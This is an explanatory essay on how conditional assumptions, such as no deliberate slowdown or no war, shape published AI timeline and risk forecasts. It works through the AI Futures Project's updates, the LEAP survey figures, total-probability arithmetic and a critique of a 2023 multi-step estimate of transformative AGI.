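# Conditional and unconditional claims in forecasts of AI progress and risk

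## What a forecast takes for granted

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date or a probability, such as the year in which machines will match human experts or the chance that they will cause a catastrophe. Many of these forecasts are conditional, meaning that they hold only if something else does, such as continued spending on computing power or the absence of a law that slows the work. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dated forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, made one such forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

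Dropping the last five words changes the claim. The authors give a better-than-even chance only for a world where nobody deliberately holds AI back, but the shortened sentence would apply that chance to the world as it turns out, including any pauses. Someone who thinks governments will probably step in during 2027 can therefore accept the original sentence and reject the shortened one. In the same post, the authors ask for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that pause began in January and the year ended without a superhuman AI researcher, the shortened forecast would be wrong, but the original would be untested because its condition had not been met.

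A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a named condition holds. A traveller makes one by telling a friend "I'll be there by six if the trains run." The friend doesn't learn from this how likely the trains are to run. On a day when the drivers may strike, the traveller might put the chance of arriving by six at 95% if the trains run, but only 60% overall. The 60% is an unconditional forecast, which takes into account every possible condition, such as a normal service, no service or a lift from a neighbour, and weights each by its probability.

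AI forecasters often give a date, usually a median, which is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2030 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen later or never as it is to happen by then. Here, a scenario is an account of a course of events or a state of the world, whether or not its writer gives it a probability. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, by law, agreement or company decision. Progress that slows because researchers run out of ideas does not count, so assuming "no slowdown" does not excuse a forecaster who failed to predict it.

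### The usual assumptions

Most AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) assume that investment will continue, that nobody will slow AI development on purpose, and that no outside event will interrupt it.

Forecasts that extend the trend of recent years assume that investment will keep growing, so level spending would not be enough. AI has improved partly because companies put more computing power and more staff into each generation of models. That growth could slow without anyone choosing to hold AI back, if companies run short of money, chips, electricity or customers. The AI Futures Project has made some allowance for this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable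 progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65% the same progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power for training and in human staff to slow, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI itself.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that timelines would lengthen if governments or AI companies slowed development, by anything from "pacing" the most advanced models to pausing outright. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) had made a fuller case for a slowdown. The commenter argued that nuclear power, human cloning and human genetic engineering are all tightly regulated, and that AI depends on chip factories that cost billions and can hardly escape official notice. The commenter added that the 2020 lockdowns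 showed how fast governments move when a threat seems big enough. Another commenter answered that the pandemic response faded quickly, and that people may not seriously call for regulation until it is too late to matter. Readers who treat a no-slowdown forecast as unconditional are in effect assuming that the chance of a slowdown is zero, which is hard to defend given these arguments, even though they don't establish how likely a slowdown is.

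A disruption is an event outside AI development that interrupts it, such as a war, a pandemic, a depression or a break in the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a blockade there could stop the growth in computing power that nearly every timeline relies on. Any one of these events is unlikely in a given year, which may be why forecasters so often leave them out, but the chance that at least one happens by 2050 is much higher.

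The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts questions of this kind to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The panel includes 60 of them and more than 330 experts, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In the survey's ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They also forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

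A forecaster can assume one of these things without assuming the others. The condition in the November update covers only deliberate slowdowns. Read strictly, the word "likely" there must already allow for the chance of a war or a market crash in 2027, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether the authors allowed for it.

### Where the condition stands

The safest place to state a condition is beside the number. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states its condition in the line that introduces its August forecasts, describing them as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so anyone who copies that line also copies the condition.

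Even when a forecast states its conditions, they can be left out of its title and of other people's summaries. The full title of the November update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no assumption attached. Twelve days later, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarized the group's view as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027", and the passage leading up to that summary also omits the condition. The omission does little harm to Tadepalli's argument, because the objections concern the technology, but readers who first encounter the forecast there will take it to be unconditional.

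A distant condition is one stated away from the forecast, in an appendix, a methods page or an earlier publication. Cotra's 2022 update gave new dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The reader who raised regulation could not tell whether those dates assumed that no slowdown would occur. The reader had to go back to Cotra's original report for a clue, where it set aside "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Few people who see a date on a chart will check an earlier report.

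A silent condition is one that the forecaster never states and sometimes has not even settled. In an appendix to its August update, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether its dates were for the world as it will be or for a world going as fast as technology allows. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for slowdowns, but the authors had not thought much about the matter, and some had assumed no such adjustment. Part of the gap between members' dates in earlier charts may therefore have come from people answering different questions. The group has since corrected the materials. There is little reason to think that less self-critical forecasters have been more consistent.

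When a forecast doesn't state its assumptions, it is hard to tell what people who dispute it disagree about. In a post written "contra" the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That number could reflect only his view of the technology, or it could also include some chance of a pause. The next sentence of the post, about the end of 2028, carries a condition ("if we do nothing to slow down"), and a later remark that collective action would make "these timelines" longer suggests that the 2027 number also assumes no pause. If it does, the two parties disagree about the technology, but otherwise they might disagree about little except politics.

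### "If it happens at all" and "if the world matches this scenario"

Two other kinds of condition are easy to miss because they do not look like assumptions about the world.

One assumption comes from the way surveys ask about dates. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happens. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the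 probability at 80%, and that the experts' median year was 2050. For superforecasters, the figures were 80% and 2047.

The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%. This kind of "if at all" condition always makes an event look nearer than the forecaster thinks it is. The question, as the institute reports it, contains no assumption about slowdowns or disruptions, so a careful panellist should have considered both. An answer can therefore be conditional on AGI arriving without assuming anything about politics or war.

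Anything a forecaster derives from a story about the future carries a scenario condition. *AI 2027* describes itself as "one of many possible futures" and has two endings, one where the leading developers race ahead and one where they slow down. A date late in the story depends on everything that happens before it. Readers evidently took the title as a prediction, because in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a notice "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. These dates can differ because, if a forecaster's probability peaks early and then trails off over decades, the most likely year comes well before the date at which the total probability reaches 50%.

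A forecast based on a scenario is still conditional after forecasters adjust the scenario's timeline to fit events. In August the AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that the world will pass through the same stages as the scenario, only more slowly. Surveys raise a similar problem. LEAP's panellists have forecast when a "rapid AI progress" scenario will come about. If an economist then estimates wages or growth in such a scenario, the result is not a forecast of either until someone estimates how likely the scenario is.

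### Why forecasters publish one or the other

Conditional forecasts are often the honest choice, despite their assumptions. A person who has spent years measuring how much AI speeds up programmers may have no special insight into treaties or elections, and a number that mixes the two kinds of judgment hides the more useful one. The AI Futures Project gave a similar reason in August for choosing conditional forecasts, which it judged "more informative" than an attempt to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) makes the related argument that experts tend to know more than they can put into a single probability. Asking them what they would expect in each of several possible worlds, and how likely each world is, draws out their reasoning. In Molly's illustration, an expert who starts by giving an event a 10%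 chance thinks through one related question in this way and ends at 13%.

Conditional forecasts also help people who can change the condition. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if nobody does. An unconditional date could mislead that legislator. If forecasters expect a strict law and give later dates because of it, the legislator might conclude that there is plenty of time and vote against the law.

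Metaculus, an online platform that pools and scores its users' predictions, has a question type called a conditional pair. Users forecast the same event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it does not. In an early example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), users gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. Paired forecasts can show that people disagree about how two events are connected even when they agree on the overall chance of each.

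People who must act but can't influence the condition are usually better off with the unconditional forecast. The friend who is cooking dinner wants to know when the traveller will arrive, whether or not there is a strike. A pension fund or a student choosing a degree is in the same position with AI. The commenter on Cotra's update worried that if regulation ends up delaying AI by 20 years, every timeline that assumed no such delay will have left out one of the biggest factors. The same commenter granted that such a timeline is not misleading if its author labels it as conditional from the start.

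Unconditional forecasts are also easier to score, because anyone can check them once the date has passed. A good score may be partly luck, though, since a forecaster who badly underestimated the technology will look accurate if a pause happens to stop it. A conditional forecast may never be scored, because its condition may not be met. When that happens on Metaculus, the question is annulled and nobody gains or loses from their answers.

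That rule works only if someone can tell whether the condition was met. Metaculus ensures this by letting users build such pairs only from existing yes-or-no questions, each with its own written criteria. Published timelines seldom include such criteria. If several companies each hold back a model for a few months in 2027, reasonable people could disagree about whether that was a "substantial" slowdown, and therefore about whether the November forecast had failed. The August wording is even harder to apply, because no industry moves quite as fast as is technically feasible.

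## Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

Someone who has only a forecast of what will happen if nobody slows AI down needs two more numbers to work out what will happen overall: the chance that nobody does, and the chance of the event if somebody does. The law of total probability combines the three numbers:

P(A) = P(A|C) × P(C) + P(A|not C) × P(not C)

A is the event, such as the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by a certain date, and C is the condition, such as the absence of a slowdown. P(A) is the unconditional probability of the event. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A|C) is the probability of the event if the condition holds, which is the number given in a conditional forecast. P(C) is the probability that the condition holds, and P(not C) is 100% minus P(C). P(A|not C) is the probability of the event if the condition fails. Published forecasts rarely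 include this number, so readers usually have to estimate it themselves.

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The case without a slowdown contributes 60% × 70%, or 42 percentage points. The case with one contributes 15% × 30%, or 4.5 points, so the unconditional forecast is 46.5%. Because that is below 50%, the forecaster can call the event "more likely than not" only if they also state the assumption of no slowdown.

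A fairly low chance of a slowdown, about 22%, is enough to make "more likely than not" untrue. The forecast starts at 60% and falls by 0.45 percentage points for each percentage point of that chance, which brings it down to 50%.

Multiplying 60% by 70% gives 42%, which leaves out the chance that the event happens despite a slowdown. The difference between the 60% and the 15% also doesn't measure how much a slowdown would change the probability of the event, because governments may be most likely to act when AI is advancing fastest.

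The formula extends to any number of branches, as long as they don't overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%. If the same forecaster also sees a 10% chance of a war or other disruption without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of the event in that case, the branches have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the event's total probability is 36% + 4.5% + 2% = 42.5%. A forecaster who lists "slowdown, 30%" and "disruption, 20%" as separate branches has to assign the worlds that contain both to a single branch to avoid counting them twice.

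### An unconditional date for AGI

The experts' AGI forecast from LEAP's eighth wave is a good practice case because its condition is simple. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives the quartiles under the same condition, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The second half of the formula is zero here, because AGI can't arrive by any of these years if it doesn't arrive before 2100. The unconditional chance for each year is therefore the conditional chance multiplied by 80%.

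| By the year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. Since 50% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, a straight line between them reaches it in 2057 or 2058. If the yearly chance of AGI is already falling by then, the median is a little earlier.

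The other quartiles shift by different amounts. Under the same straight-line assumption, the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving moves only from 2039 to about 2042, but the year by which it has a 75% chance moves from 2065 to about 2091. The survey gives no detail between 2065 and 2100, so the 2091 figure should be read only as "late in the century". If the experts had put the chance of AGI this century below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, however early the conditional median was.

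These results are approximate because they come from multiplying group medians. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

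The forecast is also about what a panel will agree on, which is a different event from AGI arriving. The forum writer titotal raised this problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, using a question from LEAP's first wave about how panellists would describe AI progress in 2030. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The forecaster also gives a 90% chance that the panel will call progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance that it will do so if it isn't. By the law of total probability, the forecaster should give a 36% chance that the panel calls progress rapid.

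In the first wave, the institute actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", but its report at first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another reader complained. In the eighth wave, it did ask for a probability.

When an event is likely, the possibility of panel error lowers the answer instead of raising it. If panellists think the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, an answer of 80% corresponds to a belief of 87.5% in AGI itself. Nobody knows how much they allowed for error, if at all. The definition of AGI is a little uncertain too. The institute's post sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar. None of this affects the multiplication,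 but it does affect which event the 2057 or 2058 date refers to. LEAP's risk forecasts, such as the median expert's 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, need no such conversion because they are already unconditional.

### What can be inferred without all the numbers

An unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Metaculus users gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling in value if Bing gained market share and a 44% chance if it didn't, so an overall forecast of 40% or 60% would have been incoherent. When a forecaster publishes both conditional probabilities and the overall one, readers can calculate the implied probability of the condition. In the invented example, an overall forecast of 50% would imply that the forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at about 22%.

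A reader can use a single conditional forecast to put bounds on the unconditional one. Suppose the reader accepts the AI Futures Project's better-than-even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 20%. The reader should then give the event more than a 40% chance overall, because the cases without a slowdown alone contribute more than 50% × 80%. If the reader also thinks a slowdown can't make the event more likely, the overall chance can be no higher than the group's conditional one. These bounds are fairly close together, and finding them doesn't require estimating how much a slowdown would delay the event.

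Leaving out the bad branches usually makes a forecaster's range of dates too narrow as well as too early. In the LEAP figures, including the worlds without AGI this century widens the middle half of the forecast from 26 years to almost 50. The range can also be too narrow when AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Suppose the expected date is 2030 without a slowdown, with a standard deviation of two years, and 2040 with one, with a standard deviation of five years. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall expected date is 2033 and the standard deviation is about 5.6 years, nearly three times that of the forecast without a slowdown.

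The arithmetic behind this is the law of total variance. The overall variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within the branches plus the variance between their expected dates. In this example the first part is 10.3 and the second is 21, so about two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing which branch will occur. Adding the omitted branch would instead narrow the range if that branch had the same expected date and a smaller spread. A treaty that fixed a date for a particular system could do this, but wars and pauses seldom make dates easier to predict.

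Nearly everyone leaves out the branch where the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of that probability comes from the branch the report leaves out. The same adjustment would barely change a forecast of 50%, but very small probabilities often depend more on the chance of an error than on the calculation itself.

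### Chains of conditions

Very small probabilities often come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps. The chance that two steps both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Each later step's chance must be conditional on all the steps before it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) multiplies three probabilities in a simplified example: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone misuses it.

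The best-known chain of this kind about AI timelines comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, June 2023). Sanders was working at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer on AI at the drug company GSK. They entered the paper in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is already operating at scale. They estimated a probability for each of ten steps, supposedly conditional on the steps before it, and then repeated the exercise for 2100.

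| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
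| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

In its last five steps, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* puts numbers on the assumptions that most timelines leave unstated. These steps are the probabilities of avoiding delay from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemic (90%) and depression (95%). Their product is about 38%, which implies a 62% chance that at least one of these would delay an otherwise successful effort past 2043. The chance of avoiding both regulation and AI-caused delay, which are roughly slowdowns, is 63%. The chance of avoiding the disruptions, which are war, pandemic and depression, is 60%. The first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, which is the paper's forecast conditional on no derailments. Multiplying that by 38% gives its unconditional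 forecast of 0.4%.

Most of these steps multiply the chance of an event by the chance that it would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. The authors estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would cause enough delay, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. They estimated a 10% chance of a depression within 20 years and assumed that half of depressions would cause enough delay. They admit that their estimates for regulation and AI-caused delay are guesses.

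The chain's overall probability is so low mainly because of its technical steps, above all the 16% chance that running costs will be low enough. The paper estimated that matching a human brain would take 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that 15 years of progress would improve hardware by a factor of 100 at most. Much of that 16% comes from the possibility that AGI will need far less computation than a brain.

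On LEAP's figures, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2043 is roughly a quarter, about 60 times the chain's result. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's definition of AGI, which doesn't require robots and allows a cost of up to five times that of human labour. But removing the robot step only raises the chain's result to about 0.7%, so most of the gap must come from the looser cost limit, the requirement to operate at scale, or a real disagreement about the technology.

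### The multiple-stage fallacy

Seven years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this way of forecasting in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote the essay, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's method would then have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

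Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier steps. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than expected, so the chance of winning the fifth is now above 50%. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to imagine a surprise vividly enough to revise their other beliefs. The error can be large. If two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%, while multiplying the two original figures gives 25%.

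He also thought that forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities near 100%, so that a long enough list of steps makes any outcome look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. To reach 50%, the ten steps would have to average more than 93%. People who have learned to distrust overconfidence will hesitate to assign probabilities that high to every step.

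Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that future technology can revive them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones going well, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that imagining a run of surprises is hard and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less. But he pointed out that businesses estimate the share of visitors who will become customers this way, and do better than by guessing the overall rate. He also noted that two disputed examples are too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts, which still seems right. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and the label "fallacy" fits only when someone can point to a wrong number or a route to the outcome that the chain leaves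 out.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders addressed the objection in a section on whether their framework was "a trick". They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They denied having left out other routes, because their steps don't depend on any particular design of AI. They also listed their adjustments for earlier steps. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expected faster construction of chip factories and power plants, a lower risk from natural pandemics, and higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics. They included the 41% estimate for 2100 to show that the framework can give a high answer when there is enough time.

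The 2100 result rebuts the charge that the method can only produce tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that the 2043 inputs are properly conditional, and some don't seem to be. The authors' rate for depressions in a world nearing AGI, 0.5% a year, is the same as the historical rate they derived from one depression in about 200 years. The war step has a bigger problem, because the estimate depends mostly on Taiwan's dominance in chip-making, yet the step comes after one in which the world has expanded chip production enormously. Much of that new capacity would probably be elsewhere. Conditioning on the earlier steps could make strict regulation either more or less likely. AGI that is visibly close may provoke strict laws, as the authors argue, but such laws would also have held back the technical steps, so a world that has passed those steps may well have lax regulation.

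These mistakes matter less than they seem to. Setting the war step to 100% raises the result from 0.4% to about 0.6%, and removing all five derailments raises it only to 1.1%. An error of this kind could change the conclusion only if it were in the technical steps, where better algorithms, faster learning, lower costs and better robots may largely be one trend. The paper advises readers who believe this to keep the least likely of the linked steps and set the others to 100%. Doing that gives these four steps a combined probability of 16% and, with the remaining steps unchanged, raises the result to about 2.8%.

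The missing routes may matter more. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right total only if transformative AGI is impossible whenever any step fails. The paper includes separate steps for harmful events but none for helpful ones, such as a race between governments that pours money into AI, or an expensive early AGI that makes a scientific breakthrough. If events like these have just a 2% chance of producing transformative AGI in a world that would otherwise have failed one of the technical steps, the total rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%, and most of it comes from these events. One likely reply is that the steps already allow for rapid progress. To some extent they do, since the estimates for chips and power include some very fast growth, but it is hard to believe that they allow for it to within two percentage points.

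A more cautious way to use a chain is to present the result as a minimum. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this with its estimate of more than 10% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, noting that such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake of listing many routes to an outcome and adding up their probabilities. For five independent routes with a 20% chance each, the sum is 100%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

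### The 2023 chain in late 2026

Some of the 2023 reasoning can already be checked, and the parts about money have proved least accurate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the data-centre revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia had grown by about 50% a year, a rate they called "blistering", and calculated that it would reach $36 trillion a year in 2042 if that continued. The same growth rate implies about $55 billion in 2026. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter was therefore almost twice the projected figure for the whole year. Revenue also rises when prices do, so the number of chips has not necessarily grown as fast.

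The authors also thought that a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for a speculative AGI project. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that five technology companies had together committed more than $3 trillion (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, but it makes the 46% probability for chips and power look too low.

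*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* said in 2023 that "something's missing" from algorithms, citing slow progress on walking robots, simulated worms and self-driving cars. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks have checkable answers, and most are in software. This is a good reason to raise the 60% estimate for algorithms, though it is little evidence about robots or about learning physical work. Raising both that estimate and the one for chips and power to 100% would still bring the overall probability to only about 1.4%, because the 16% for running costs and the 40% for fast learning remain. Those two estimates concern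 nearly all human work, and nobody can check them yet.

None of the five derailments has stopped AI progress so far. If the risk were constant from year to year, getting this far would raise the chance of avoiding them all until 2043 from 38% to about 45%. But the authors expected war and regulation to become more likely as AGI came closer, so less of the risk fell in the early years. They also advised anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut the derailment risks substantially, since there would be less time for anything to go wrong.

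## What published AI timelines and risk estimates assume

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each derailment its own probability. Most people who publish AI timelines leave derailments out and say so in a caption, an appendix or the wording of a survey question. They rarely say what the date would be with derailments included, so readers have to work it out from their other publications.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

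The AI Futures Project published *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) in April 2025 to support the dates in *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", defined as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing power.

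According to its caption, the main chart's forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe (the examples given are a solar flare, a pandemic and a nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. The most obvious omission is an economic depression. The notes to one of the models repeat the assumptions about catastrophes and slowdowns but not the one about supply chains.

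The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two models. The first extends the trend in AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The second estimates when AI will match the best humans on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap in ability, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback.

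Lifland and Jurkovic's second model assumes that investment growth will slow. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029, because training costs can hardly keep rising so fast unless a superhuman coder has arrived by then. It makes a similar cut to the contribution of human researchers from about 2028. A reader who expects investment growth to slow at the end of the decade would therefore count the slowdown twice by adding a further delay, though a collapse in funding could justify one.

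The halving mostly affects late dates. A milestone that needs six years of progress at the pace of early 2025 would arrive at the start of 2031, or at the start of 2033 if all progress ran at half speed from the start of 2029. A milestone that needs only three years would arrive at the start of 2028 in both cases. What investors do in the 2030s therefore has very little effect on a median of 2027 or 2028, but a large effect on the late end of the range.

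Lifland's median was 2027 in the first model and 2028 in the second. His "all-things-considered" forecast, which was meant to account for both models and "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics", had a median of 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used only the second model. Their median was 2032 in that model and 2033 all things considered. Jurkovic's median was 2027 in both models and 2028 all things considered.

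These gaps are two or three years for Lifland and one year for FutureSearch. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Lifland recalled that his instinct had been to push the overall forecast later because of "unknown unknowns" in the model, which suggests that the gaps do not measure the forecasters' allowance for wars, pandemics and regulation.

Later corrections to the models support him. In May 2025, after a reader's criticism, he corrected how they handled diminishing returns to research and made several smaller changes. The first model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. The second model now gave about the same date as his overall forecast from April, even though it still assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown. If the original gap had been an allowance for disruptions, better modelling of research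 could not have closed it. A further bug, disclosed in December, had changed the second model's median by about nine months by overstating how much AI would speed up research along the way.

Jurkovic's ranges also suggest this. Including the chance of a war or a ban should move the late end of a forecast later. His 80% range ended in 2033 under the first model and in 2044 under the second, but his all-things-considered range ended in 2040. That looks more like a compromise between the two models than an added allowance for bad events.

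The gap doesn't set an upper limit on disruption risk either. A forecaster might add two years for a possible war and subtract one because the model seems too slow in some other respect, and only the net change of one year would appear.

### "All things considered", but still conditional

The AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts three times since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported the first revision in April, and the others followed in August and November. Most of these forecasts concern an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

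| Published | Milestone | Lifland's overall median | Kokotajlo's overall median | Condition about slowdowns | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | not given | None in the models; unclear for the overall forecast | Chart caption |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | mid-2032 | late 2029 | Unclear | Supplement, since corrected |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 | Not stated | – |
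| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | November 2027 | As fast as is technically feasible | Summary and appendix |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Same sentence |

The forecasters gave nearly all technical reasons for their adjustments. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow AI progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions after weighing his intuitions, the weaknesses of the time-horizon data and some private information. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought and because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed them.

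By August the group had decided that its forecasts assumed a world moving as fast as technology allows, but the chart showing them is still labeled "all-things-considered". The label means that the group went beyond its model, but not that it accounted for politics.

Halstead's August forecast shows how misleading the label could be. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, because the input data were rough, AI's poor judgment or misaligned goals might become the bottleneck, and there could be unknown unknowns. The reduction doesn't account for slowdowns, which his forecast excludes by definition. A reader who assumed it did would wrongly infer that he saw an 11% to 14% chance of a slowdown preventing the automated coder from arriving.

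The late tails also reflect technical uncertainty. Lifland's 90th percentile in August was October 2070, which leaves a 10% chance that no automated coder exists by then, even if nobody tries to stop it. That tail doesn't include delays from regulation, because the forecast's condition rules them out. It is less clear whether the condition also rules out wars and pandemics, since the only example given is government intervention to slow AI down.

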